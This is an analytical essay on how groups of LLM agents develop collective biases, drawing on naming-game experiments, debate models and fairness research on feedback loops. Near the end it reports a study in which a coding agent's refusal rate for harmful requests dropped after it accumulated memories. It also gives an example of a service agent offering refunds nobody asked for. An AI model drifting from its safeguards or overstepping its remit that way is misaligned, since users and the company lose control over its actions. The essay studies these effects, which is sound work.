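Okawa also tried mixing temperatures instead of models. On the investment task, groups with a range of temperatures around 1.5 had a bias score of 0.898, compared with 0.918 for groups at a temperature of 1.5. On the judging task, the scores were 0.876 and 0.895. Most of the bias remained, and if the reported margins are standard errors, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

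### Evidence from real decisions

None of these experiments studied a group of deployed agents making real decisions about people. The income and credit study came from a research lab at Visa, but it used public datasets, and its bank customer data dates from 1994. The student predictions used a dataset from 2008, and the workplace was simulated. So the studies can't show how often discussion between agents has led to someone losing a loan or a job.

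Real systems could be less biased or more biased than those in the experiments. A company is unlikely to tell its agents to weigh an applicant's race, as Li and colleagues did, and a person may check the decision. But deployed agents read outside documents, and even a harmless-looking sentence can change the result. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents treated three visa applicants about equally. When the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements, the first agent strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and the later agents favoured that applicant even more.

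A company that runs such debates could easily measure the effect of discussion. Each agent already answers before it sees the other agents' answers, so the company only needs to keep those first answers and compare them with the final decisions on the same applicants.

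## Was the bias missing from the single agent, or missed by the test?

Comparing the agents' first answers with the group's final decision shows that the discussion changed something, but not whether the bias was new. Ashery and colleagues imply that it was when they describe, in their abstract, strong collective biases "even when agents exhibit no bias individually". If that were literally true, no test of a single agent could have revealed the groups' preference for M over Q.

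The body of the paper contains a more careful claim, that the agents only appear unbiased when tested in their first interaction. Whether this means they are unbiased depends on what an agent has to do to count as unbiased.

### Neutral at the start or neutral throughout

Ashery and colleagues count an agent as initially neutral if it chooses each name equally often when its memory is empty. Flint and colleagues use the same standard, and accept a model as neutral between two words if the share of first choices going to each word is within roughly 0.7 percentage points of 50%.

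An agent is neutral throughout if swapping the two names everywhere in its memory also swaps its probabilities. Write *q*(M | *s*) for the probability that it chooses M in memory state *s*, and *s*′ for the same state with Q and M exchanged. The condition is

*q*(M | *s*) = *q*(Q | *s*′) for every memory state *s*.

Such an agent may still copy its partner or repeat whatever worked last time, as long as it does so in the same way for both letters. An empty memory contains no letters to swap, so the condition only requires that the agent be equally likely to choose either letter first. An agent can meet that requirement and still treat the letters differently once it has some in memory.

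Llama 3.1's first choice between Q and M, for example, was close to even. But after failing to match twice, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next with a probability of 0.848, while an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. If the agent were neutral throughout, the two probabilities would be equal. Ashery and colleagues note that the agents' strategies are "not symmetric under a re-labelling" of the names.

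The asymmetry begins a round earlier, in the second round. The paper counts that round as neutral because the average over the four possible histories did not differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.110). But an agent that had played Q against M switched to M 95.1% of the time, while one that had played M against Q switched to Q 99.5% of the time. The p-value implies about 1,000 samples per history, which makes this gap of 4.4 percentage points about six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The average hid the gap because it mixed histories that almost always lead to M with histories that almost always lead to Q.

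The base version of Llama 3.1 shows a larger asymmetry. An agent repeated one of two random strings with probability 0.689 after matching on it, and the other with probability 0.466. The researchers read these figures directly from the model's output probabilities, so there is no sampling error. They had also drawn random pairs of strings until they found one with a nearly even first choice. This made the model neutral at the start but did not constrain its choices in the other memory states.

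### Why a direction needs an asymmetry

If every agent is neutral throughout and nothing else in the set-up favours a name, the group can't have a collective bias. The proof is short. Suppose the following all treat Q and M alike:

- the agents' choice rules
- the starting state
- the interaction rule, which covers who meets whom, how agents earn points and what enters their memories.

Now write down the complete record of a run, with every meeting and every choice, and exchange Q and M throughout to get its mirror image. Both records start from equally likely states. At each later step, the same two agents are equally likely to meet in both, and each choice is as likely as its mirror image because *q*(M | *s*) = *q*(Q | *s*′). Multiplying these probabilities together shows that the whole record is exactly as likely as its mirror image. Every record in which M wins has a mirror image in which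 Q wins, so adding up the records gives

P(M wins) = P(Q wins).

The argument holds for any group size, memory length, network and strength of conformity. Every run may still end in complete agreement, but only through random lock-in, where the letter is a matter of chance. Under these conditions, the probability that all 40 runs end on the same letter is about one in 550 billion.

Directional bias therefore needs an asymmetry. In the letter games, both letters earned the same points, every memory started empty, and each agent saw the letters in random order, which leaves the choice rule as the only remaining source. In the naming games that mixed strong and weak models, the starting state was also asymmetric, because each model's agents began with a memory full of their own label.

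The same argument applies to Ensign and colleagues' urn model of policing. If two districts have equal crime rates and start with equal numbers of balls, the model is symmetric, and each district is equally likely to end up with more of the patrols. If the rates are equal but district A starts with six balls and B with four, A ends up with more than half of the patrols in about 75% of runs. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the district with 11% eventually gets almost all the patrols in every run. The officers record crime accurately in all three cases, but that doesn't rule out a directional bias, because accurate records will differ between districts whose crime rates differ.

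In Okawa's equation for debates, an agent that is neutral at the start stays neutral, because its own lean is a single number, *h*, that doesn't change between rounds. If the agent is equally likely to choose either option at first, *h* is zero, and reversing the group's lean exactly reverses the agent's response. Llama 3.1 doesn't behave like this in the letter games, because its lean depends on what is in its memory. A single estimate of *h* could therefore miss the asymmetry that decides the outcome.

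### How much would a full test have to cover?

For two names, a full test is feasible. With four possible combinations of choices per round, an agent that remembers up to *H* rounds has

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^*H* = (4^(*H*+1) − 1)/3

possible memory states. With five rounds, that is 1,365. One of these is the empty memory, and the rest form 682 mirrored pairs.

Flint and colleagues in effect ran this test when they extracted each model's choice rule for their simulations. Measuring the rule didn't require any interaction between agents, yet the simulated groups behaved much like real ones. This is strong evidence that the collective bias was already present in the single agent's choice rule.

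However, an asymmetry in the agents is not enough to predict which name will win. Llama 3.1 leaned towards Q in the second round, but Q lost. Ashery and colleagues point out that a forecast from that round alone would be wrong, because the outcome depends on how often each memory state occurs as the game goes on. The group's structure also matters. GPT-4o groups favoured "she" when all agents could meet, but "he" on a sparser network. So a collective bias in a neutral set-up requires an asymmetry in the agents, but the group helps determine which name benefits.

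The number of memory states grows quickly:

| Names | Rounds remembered | Memory states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,398,101 |
| 10 | 5 | about 10 billion |

In open conversation, nobody can list the states, because the agents can write anything. It may also be unclear what to swap. Swapping "he" and "she" in a conversation is fairly simple, but swapping the names of two companies makes many statements about them false.

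Testers can still swap names in a sample of cases. De Nobili did this with groups of 400 agents on a grid, swapping "yes" and "no" in all prompts and answers in half of the runs. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about 90% of the agents ended up in whichever state "yes" stood for. A test of one agent would have caught this bias easily, because De Nobili's fitted choice rule implies that, at the lowest temperature, an agent says "yes" about 94% of the time even when all four neighbours say "no".

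Another option is to balance the questions. *Physics of Agents* (2026) used questions on which each of two answer labels was correct equally often, so that seeking the truth could not favour either label. Agents in groups of the same small Llama model still leaned against one label before they interacted, and the share choosing it then fell from 39% to 16% during the discussion.

For open conversation, a tester could save prompts from real runs, swap the names and ask the model again. This would test histories that groups actually produce, but it could miss an asymmetry in a history that didn't come up in those runs.

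Li and colleagues report that groups amplify bias "even when isolated agents operate neutrally", but an ordinary test can miss an isolated agent's bias. If the question is whether a certain patient should get priority for an organ transplant, most models say yes whoever the patient is, so their answers don't show whether they favor some patients over others. In Li and colleagues' own test, the isolated agents were not neutral by the study's measure. Li and colleagues divide all later scores by the first agent's average score, which would be zero if that agent had always split evenly between the three candidates, so at least some of its splits must have been uneven.

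### Fair components that become unfair together

So far, the single-agent tests were incomplete. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that combining components can cause unfairness even when each component is fair by a complete definition. They use individual fairness, which requires a program to treat similar people similarly. For each task, a number *D*(*u*, *v*) between 0 and 1 states how different two people are in the respects that matter for it. If *p_u* and *p_v* are their chances of a positive decision, the program is fair when

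|*p_u* − *p_v*| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*) for every pair of people.

This covers every pair, so there is no untested case in which a component's unfairness could hide.

In Dwork and Ilvento's main example, a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page. Suppose Ann and Beth are equally qualified, so the job advertiser bids for each of them 50% of the time. Ann is much more likely to buy household goods, so the household advertiser bids for her 80% of the time and for Beth 20%. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task. But if the household advertiser always wins when both bid, Ann sees the job advertisement 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time and Beth sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

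Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people can differ, some pair of fair programs will become unfair when they compete like this, whatever rule settles the ties. Their proof for the simple case uses the same calculation. If two people have the same chance *p*′ of a bid for the job advertisement, their chances of seeing it are (1 − *p_u*)*p*′ and (1 − *p_v*)*p*′, which differ whenever *p_u* and *p_v* do. This example has no feedback loop, so no gain is involved.

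One solution is to choose an advertiser at random first and let only that one decide whether to bid. If each is chosen half the time, Ann and Beth both see the job advertisement 25% of the time. The drawback is that half of the spaces stay empty instead of a quarter.

Unfairness can also arise when every component has the same task. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in qualification, and every college admits one with a probability of 30% and the other with 20%. Each college is fair because the gap in probability is no larger than the gap in qualification. The gap in their chances of getting into at least one college is 10 percentage points if they each apply to one, 17 points if they apply to four and 8 points if they apply to ten. By the same standard, the system is therefore unfair when they apply to four colleges but fair when they apply to ten.

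These results are consistent with the symmetry argument. The household advertiser treats Ann and Beth differently, which its own standard of fairness allows, and the colleges start from a permitted gap of 10 points. Two equally qualified students who apply to the same colleges still have equal chances of a place.

Measuring fairness by group averages can hide such problems, much as the average over four histories hid Llama 3.1's asymmetry. Suppose the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general. Women may then see it as often as men do, on average. But if the household advertiser still outbids it for new mothers, the extra advertisements go to other women, and new mothers still miss out.

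Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't establish that a system is fair, or that it is unfair. For example, agents that strongly prefer the label M can still form an unbiased system if a coin toss before each run decides which of two real options is called M. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, a later paper by Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, treats it as well understood that fair components may form an unfair system. It studies decisions made in stages, where people can drop out along the way.

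### Which claim stands

The strong version of the claim about LLM agents is false, because a group can't favour one name if its agents are neutral throughout and the set-up is neutral too. Ashery and colleagues' experiments support the weaker claim that a group can have a directional bias that its members' first choices don't reveal.

In their reply to critics, Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that collective bias is hard to reduce to "static biases in training data alone". Their experiments don't show where the asymmetry came from, but it is static in the sense that the model's probabilities in each memory state stay fixed throughout the game.

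They could reasonably answer that most people wouldn't call a lean a preference if it appears only after two failed matches, and that an agent on its own would never have such a history. That is partly a dispute about the word "bias". But a researcher can measure the lean by putting the same history into a single agent's prompt, so it is a property of the agent. Either way, developers face the same practical problem, because a test of the first choice would not find the lean.

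## Which lessons from fairness research carry over to LLM agents?

Testing agents individually can miss a bias that determines what a group does. Fairness researchers have found similar problems in policing, recommendation and lending, and four of their results look useful to people building groups of agents. The evidence that these results apply to agents is good for some and thin for others. Most of the parallels are inferences, because studies of agents rarely draw them.

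### Test the closed loop as well as its parts

Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair components can form an unfair system, and in the urn model, patrols can become skewed even when the records are accurate. The lesson that a system can be biased when its parts are not carries over well to LLM agents, since groups of agents settled on option M even though their members' first choices were evenly split.

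*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* reports simulations of 12 systems on the income task and 8 on the credit task, and concludes that nobody can predict a multi-agent system's behavior from the behavior of its agents. That is too strong as a general rule, because Flint and colleagues predicted group behavior from single agents. But they needed the agent's probabilities in every memory state, which nobody can list for open conversation, so the practical option in that setting is to run the group.

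*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) shows that the test needs a control. The researchers gave 25 agents different jobs and opinions and had them discuss topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds. Each group run had a matching solo run, in which the same agents started from the same first-round texts but afterwards saw only their own writing. The variance of opinions fell by 44% on average in the solo runs. In the groups it fell by 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whom, and 98 of 108 groups ended less diverse than their solo runs. Without the solo runs, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to discussion.

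Variance measures how one-sided a group has become, but not whether the same side keeps winning. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used a design that can distinguish these outcomes. They rebuilt Salganik and colleagues' music market with agents running on 13 models and the lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For every model, 1,440 agents chose independently. There were also 16 separate worlds per model, each with 720 agents who saw how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. Half of these worlds also sorted the list by recommendations.

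Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world deviated from the independent choices and how much the worlds differed from one another. If the worlds deviate far but resemble each other, the bias is directional, but if they also differ a lot, many of the winners are due to chance. Both measures rose for every model. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the independent choices did for all 13 models, which points to substantial random lock-in.

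Averaged over the models, the agents' choices differed from independent choices about nine times as much as people's did when lists were unsorted, and four times as much when they were sorted. People's choices also moved back towards the independent ranking over time in 15 of 16 worlds, while the agents' choices moved back much less consistently. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with sorted lists. The comparison is rough because people listened to real songs and the agents only read lyrics.

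Taken together, these studies suggest what an audit of a group should include:

- **Solo runs** of the same agents over the same number of rounds.
- **Many group runs.** For an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the 5% level, about 30 runs are enough if one option wins 75% of the time. If it wins 60%, the test needs about 190 runs, and at 55% about 780. Flint and colleagues used 1,000 per setting.
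- **Several group sizes**, including the one the developer plans to use. Llama 3.1's preference for "straight" over "gay" reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have missed it.
- **Swapped labels** in half of the runs. If "yes" wins whatever it stands for, the agents prefer the word. If the same option wins under both labels, the bias is about the option itself.

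Researchers have not settled on a common test. The *MALIBU Benchmark* (2025), which measures implicit bias in groups of LLMs, noted that no standard benchmark existed, and later proposals measure different things. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that developers of high-stakes screening systems report, before deployment, how far a biased instruction shifts the system's results. De Nobili also proposes a pre-deployment test, which comes closest to the full list because it uses several group sizes and swaps labels. But some of those settings had as few as six runs, which is enough to detect a blatant preference but not a slight one.

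### Measure the gain

In Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, retraining turns an initial lean of μ into μ/(1 − ε), where ε is the gain. The coin can again stand for a lender's two groups of borrowers. Okawa's debate model gives the same formula for slight leans. A group stops changing when *m* = tanh[β(*J* · *m* + *h*)]. For small numbers, tanh changes almost nothing, so *m* is roughly β*J* · *m* + β*h*, and solving for *m* gives

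*m* ≈ β*h*/(1 − β*J*).

Both loops therefore multiply a small bias by 1/(1 − gain). Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from their equations. In the table, the lender starts with a 10-percentage-point gap between two groups' default rates, and the debate starts with agents that pick A 50.5% of the time on their own.

| Gain | 1/(1 − gain) | Lender's final gap | Final share choosing A |
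|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 13.3 points | 50.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 16.7 points | 50.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | not possible | 55% |
| 1.5 | formula fails | not possible | 93% |

The lender's loop and a debate differ at higher gains. In this example, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than ½ − μ, which keeps every probability below 100%. The lender's loop can therefore never double the original gap, let alone run away, whereas a debate has no such limit.

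The formula also overstates large leans. If an agent picks A 60% of the time on its own and the gain is 0.9, the formula predicts a lean of about 2, although the maximum is 1. The full equation gives 0.66, or 83% of agents choosing A. Real debates may also end before the lean stops growing. At a gain of 0.9, a small lean grows by a factor of about 5 in seven rounds, only half of the eventual increase.

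A designer can estimate the gain by querying one agent at a time. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, showing an agent a list of other agents' opinions, varying the split, and recording which opinion the agent then supported. If the agent has little preference of its own between the two opinions, the gain of a group in which every agent sees all the others' opinions is how steeply the agent's support for an opinion rises with the share of others who hold it, measured near an even split.

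When this gain is above 1 and the agents' own lean is weak enough, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members don't favour. At a gain of 2, for example, the paper's formula implies that a group can get stuck even if its agents pick their favourite 74% of the time when they see an even split. By this formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In tests where groups started with 95% of agents on the side they didn't favour, the formula correctly separated most of the groups that stayed there from those that moved back.

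These measurements may not transfer from one task to another. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) measured how much a model's accuracy changed when it saw other agents' answers. For the largest Llama 3 model it tested, the change ranged from 2 to 45 percentage points, depending on how the test presented the other agents. Okawa estimated that GPT models tend to move away from the majority, yet GPT-5 mini followed it strongly enough to get stuck on almost a third of the opinion pairs. A published conformity score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring conformity on the actual task with the actual prompt.

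The gain also doesn't matter much if the agents would agree anyway. De Nobili estimated the strength of an agent's own lean and the pull of its neighbours from logs of agents' choices, using a regression on how many of an agent's four neighbours said "yes". In the small Llama 3.1 model at the lowest temperature, the lean was about eight times as strong as the pull of one neighbour. At those values, a small shift in the neighbours' answers near an even split would produce a shift less than 5% as large in the agents' own answers. The loop would already be so weak that showing agents fewer answers, which helped in Okawa's debates, would achieve little. The designer would have to deal with the lean itself, for instance by changing the prompt or swapping the labels between runs.

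### Sample during the discussion

In Taori and Hashimoto's example, a program that always picks the most likely label turns a group that is two-thirds nurses into one that is all nurses, while a program that samples labels keeps the share at two-thirds. Okawa's debates are consistent with this, since groups at low temperatures quickly reached a biased consensus.

The match is only partial, though. At a temperature of 1, the labelling program reproduces the proportions in the training data. Debates have no such neutral setting, because their gain is conformity divided by temperature. At a temperature of 1, the gain can be above or below 1, depending on how strongly the agents conform.

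Raising the temperature doesn't always help either. In De Nobili's experiments, groups of Mistral 7B agents were almost unanimous even at a temperature of 3.2. Flint and colleagues report that the collective biases they found hold across temperatures, and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found no significant effect of temperature on how agents responded to a majority. The last result may be due to the study's prompts, each of which listed the other agents in a new random order under new random names. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer for any particular list, but that answer varies with the order, most of the randomness comes from the shuffling and changing the temperature has little effect.

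Hashemi and colleagues also lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which didn't weaken herding among models without built-in reasoning. But under Okawa's theory, a lower temperature should strengthen herding, so this result doesn't show whether a higher temperature would reduce it.

Randomness makes an agent's decisions less consistent. Suppose an agent approves a borderline applicant 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. Two identical applicants would then get the same decision only 52% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, they would get the same decision about 97% of the time, and that decision would nearly always be an approval.

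A possible compromise is to sample while the agents are exchanging answers and then use a fixed rule for the final decision, such as a majority vote over separate groups that never see each other's answers. A vote also favours the top option. If each of 11 groups independently chooses A with a probability of 60%, A wins 75% of the time. But this amplification happens only once, as long as nobody adds the result to the agents' memories for the next case. None of these studies tested such a design, so a developer would have to check that it works.

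### Bring in information from outside

In the urn model, giving even a small weight to residents' reports kept patrols in both districts, and a steady supply of human labels limits how far a retrained model can drift. Outside evidence should limit drift among agents too. If a share *w* of each agent's response depends on outside evidence instead of the other agents' answers, the gain falls to (1 − *w*) times its old value. A gain of 1.5 would then fall below 1 only if *w* were more than a third. This is a rough estimate based on the debate equation, and no experiment has tested it.

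The best evidence comes from the student predictions in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, where the statistical predictor worked from the students' data and never saw what the agents wrote. The 74% reduction was for one agent instructed to favour female students. The paper's figures for the five models give a reduction of about 94% when the instruction favoured male students. But when every agent, including the judge, was instructed to favour female students, the average effect was only about 30% smaller than in the system without the predictor and judge.

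These figures don't show that the predictor was fair, because they compare results with and without the instruction, and any bias the predictor has in both cases cancels out. Outside information can also contain errors, as crime data does when reporting is unequal, and the group would inherit them.

**Private answers** help less. Fadel and colleagues had each agent write a reply that the others never saw, and prompted it to lean on its own view. This kept more variance in the public discussion than the ordinary set-up in 65 of 108 runs. But it mostly delayed the loss of variance. The groups that lost half of their variance took 3.9 rounds on average instead of 2.8, and 89 of the 108 had lost that much by round ten.

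A more elaborate method did better. It repeated arguments that had nearly disappeared and let agents change their minds only if their views shifted in the same direction when they read the arguments in two orders. It preserved more variance in 84 of 108 runs. None of its runs ended in complete agreement, compared with 21 in the ordinary set-up, but 91 groups still lost at least half of their variance.

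A private reply comes from the same model as the public one, so it probably leans the same way. Replying privately briefly protects an agent from the others' influence but gives it no new information. Okawa's agents also answered independently in the first round, and the low-temperature groups still became biased. Independent first answers therefore help measure what a discussion changes but do little to prevent the change.

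The information an agent examines for itself may matter more. In the music experiment, an agent could recommend only songs whose lyrics it had read, much as police can discover crime only in the districts they visit. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of 4, the worlds strayed less from the independent choices and differed less from one another, although the main pattern remained. Designers could therefore give each agent its own documents or test results in every round, rather than only at the start.

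People could also provide the outside information. De Nobili suggests that a human overseer could steer a group most effectively at the temperature where its opinion is easiest to sway, but the study involved no people. A group that is easy for an overseer to correct would presumably also be easy for anyone else to mislead.

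## Where does the comparison with LLM agents break down?

Several remedies from fairness research only partly apply to LLM agents. Two feedback loops can have the same gain but differ in what they feed back, how long they retain it and how many learners they involve.

### Where the output re-enters

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the decision process the output feeds back into. The table applies their five types to policing, lending, recommendation and the naming game. They didn't consider LLM agents, so the last row shows only the closest match.

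| Case | What the output changes | Type of loop | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols determine which crimes police record | The training data | ML model | Representation: the data leave out some people or places |
| Badly served users give up | Who uses the system | Sampling | Representation |
| News recommendations shift readers' opinions | The people themselves | Individual | Historical: the data are accurate but reflect earlier unfairness |
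| Recommendations shape a user's click history | The record of a person | Feature | Measurement: the record misrepresents the person |
| A high interest rate causes a default | The outcome | Outcome | Measurement |
| An agent's choice enters its partner's memory | The partner's prompt | Feature (closest match) | None fits well |

Whether a feedback loop does harm can depend on where the output re-enters the system. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested in a certain video. Users who weren't recommended the video left the platform, and each replacement came from either group with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another of their simulations, the output changed only the click histories, and the loop removed the recommender's initial error.

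The naming game is closest to a feature loop, because the model stays the same and only its input changes. But clicks carry information about users' real interests, whereas an agent's memory contains only what it and its partners chose. Those choices came from earlier memories and the model's leanings.

### No true rate to recover

In the urn model of policing, the correct outcome is for patrols to match each district's share of the crime. There is no equivalent correct split for a group of agents choosing between Q and M. An even split would defeat the purpose, because agents earn points by making the same choice as each other.

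A developer can still choose a target, such as having each letter win half of all runs or having groups choose as their members would alone. The second is the standard behind Flint and colleagues' term "collective misalignment", but a group can meet it perfectly and still reproduce all its members' prejudices. Policing also requires a value judgement, but once someone has decided that patrols should be proportional to crime, the crime rate is a matter of fact.

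Without a true rate, outside information is also less useful. Residents' reports pull the urn towards the right split because they depend on how much crime there is. Nothing outside the naming game makes Q or M correct, so an outside message in favour of Q would only add one more vote. This difference disappears when agents predict something that people can check later, such as whether a student will pass a course.

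### No useful probability to divide by

The repair for crime records divides each discovered crime by the probability of a patrol. The nearest equivalent for agents would divide each choice by the probability that the agent would make it. That probability is available when agents choose between two words, since Flint and colleagues read it directly from their models for every memory state.

Dividing each count by the agent's chance of making that choice would achieve nothing. If an agent chooses M 80% of the time, 100 choices contain about 80 Ms and 20 Qs. The corrected counts are 80/0.8 = 100 and 20/0.2 = 100, and they would be equal for any other preference too. In policing, the number of crimes found depends on both the chance of a visit and the crime rate, so dividing by the chance of a visit leaves the crime rate. The number of Ms in 100 choices depends only on the agent's chance of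 choosing M, so dividing by that chance leaves only the total number of choices.

Weighting by probability is also impractical in open conversation. If each of 100 words in a message had a probability of 0.5, the whole message would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to give a useful weight. To find out how much the other agents influenced a message, a developer needs to run the agent alone instead.

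Reweighting does make sense when agents choose what to examine. In the music market with LLM agents, only agents that had read a song's lyrics could recommend it. Dividing a song's recommendations by its number of readers removes the advantage of attracting more readers, but not the effect of popularity on whether those readers recommend it.

### Memory and retraining

A lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default before it can retrain on the results, but LLM agents have no such delay. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, small groups often agreed within a few rounds, with as many exchanges per round as there were agents. If a group of 24 agents settled in five rounds, it would need 120 exchanges, which would take four minutes at two seconds each.

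The speed at which groups of LLM agents settle makes testing easier, because a developer can run the same group 1,000 times, while nobody can rerun a city's policing from the same starting point. It also leaves little time to intervene. A monthly audit might catch a drifting credit model, but a group of agents would have settled long before the audit.

A developer can end the agents' loop by clearing their memories, but has to clear all of them at once. Each agent in the naming game remembers only five rounds, but a convention can last much longer because the agents keep repeating it to one another. If only one agent lost its memory, it would probably relearn the convention quickly, since Llama 3.1 agents nearly always copied their first partner.

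Clearing every agent's memory restarts the group with the same choice rule. If the last winner won by chance, the next one may be different, but if the choice rule is biased towards M, M will probably win again. Clearing memories still does more than a lender could achieve by deleting its model, because borrowers who defaulted under high interest rates would keep their debts and bad credit records.

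The mathematics also differs. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that basic performative prediction has no memory, because the world reacts only to the current model. An agent's reaction to a message depends on what came before, so the gain can change during a conversation even if nobody changes the model or the temperature.

### Many learners at once

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers one learner and a population that reacts to it, but in a group of agents, each one reacts to the others. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to several learners whose models jointly shape the data. In one of its examples, several navigation apps forecast travel times. Drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, and the resulting traffic becomes data for all the apps.

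At a performatively stable equilibrium, no learner would change its model after retraining on the data that all the learners' models produced together. At a Nash equilibrium, no learner could do better by changing its own model, even accounting for how the change would affect the data. The two equilibria usually differ, just as stable and optimal models do with a single learner.

For each learner *i*, let *gᵢ* = *εᵢβᵢ*/*γᵢ*. Here *β* and *γ* measure smoothness and convexity as before, and *εᵢ* measures how strongly learner *i*'s data respond to a change in all the models together. If the other models affect each learner only through its data, the condition for convergence is

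ρ = √(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *gₙ*²) < 1.

There is then exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Otherwise, a stable equilibrium may not exist.

The biased-coin example shows what happens as more learners join. Suppose two groups of borrowers would default 55% and 45% of the time at the standard interest rate. Several lenders serve the same borrowers, and each lender's predictions affect defaults with a strength of 0.25. For *n* lenders that retrain together, both the gain and ρ are 0.25*n*.

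| Lenders | Gain | Final gap in default rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 40 points |
| 4 | 1 | Grows until one group always defaults and the other never does |

If the lenders start by predicting 50% for everyone, the four-lender case reaches its limit after nine retrainings. No lender could foresee this by retraining its own model while the others kept theirs fixed, because it would measure a gain of 0.25 in every row.

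Adding learners can also cause a different kind of instability. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners that predict the same outcome, when their predictions push that outcome in the opposite direction. This creates a balancing loop if the learners adjust their models in small enough steps. But in a version with two features, Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, the system becomes chaotic once the learners' total influence is large enough, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths.

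The cause is overcorrection. In one of their simulations, each learner divides its weight between two features, and the stable weight on one of them is 0.7. With their step size of 0.05 and *n* identical learners that each have an influence of 1, the factor by which each step multiplies a small deviation from 0.7 works out to 1 − 0.21(1 + *n*). This is −0.89 for eight learners and −1.1 for nine. Both are negative, so each correction overshoots to the other side, but the swings die out with eight learners and grow with nine. At a total influence of 14, the simulation was chaotic. This isn't a runaway loop, because no option takes over.

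Groups of LLM agents could swing too if they tend to move away from the majority. In Okawa's debate equation, when conformity divided by temperature is −1.5 and the agents have almost no lean of their own, the group's lean ends up alternating between about +0.86 and −0.86 if all the agents revise at once. Having them revise one at a time would largely prevent this.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a more reassuring result for learners that all use no-regret algorithms, meaning that each learner's average loss eventually gets at least as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the learners all use the models they had at a randomly chosen moment in their history, none of them could do better on average by switching to another fixed model. This holds for any number of learners, however strongly they affect the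 data.

This is compatible with chaos because the mixture can be stable while the individual models keep changing. Common no-regret methods also take smaller steps over time, while Piliouras and Yu keep the step size fixed. But Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

These theorems don't apply directly to the naming game, because its agents follow a fixed choice rule and don't retrain to reduce a loss. If everyone plays Q, a single agent that switches to M stops matching its partners and loses points. Everyone playing Q is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing M. Based on points alone, a group playing Q should stay there, but a Llama 3.1 group switched to M.

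Remedies also depend on who controls the agents. A company that runs a whole group can change every agent's prompt or temperature. When agents from several companies interact, each company can change only its own agents and may not know the feedback gain of the whole system.

### Predictable outcomes and harmless letters

A large group of LLM agents can turn a slight lean into complete agreement, whereas an urn with equal crime rates and many starting records stays close to its starting split. Both outcomes are predictable, but an urn that starts with few records can end up at almost any split, however long it runs. Group size is therefore better compared with the number of starting records than with the length of the run.

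Averaging over separate groups, which can cancel out random lock-in, therefore changes nothing when every large group settles on the same word.

The comparison is weakest on harm. Extra surveillance and refused loans affect people's lives, but an agent's choice of word in a matching game has no direct consequences, even when the words are "White" and "African". That would change if purchasing agents choosing between two equally good suppliers always settled on the same one.

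Without a measure of harm, it is hard to judge whether a remedy is worthwhile. Random patrols take up officers' time, and random recommendations show people things they may not like. Fairness researchers can weigh these drawbacks against what people lose under the biased system. The naming games provide no measure of harm for a similar comparison.

### Stored memory

The comparison is closer when agents save what they have learned for later tasks. Clearing the prompt then no longer ends the loop, because the next agent can read the saved record.

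*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that summarised strategies from past tasks and used them in new ones. Without memories, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused only 54.4%, although the underlying model was the same. Merely having a prompt full of coding advice may explain some of the fall. The experiment also measured the safety of a single agent, not a group's preference between equivalent options.

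In another of their examples, which is closer to the lending problem, a customer service agent has records that link refunds with good feedback, and it starts offering refunds that nobody asked for. Its memory contains each past customer's reaction to what it did, but not how they would have reacted to something else. Reweighting becomes useful again because software can log the probability of each action, and the customer's reaction is a separate fact to estimate. Reweighting wouldn't correct a bad measure of success, though, since refunds may please customers but cost the company too much.

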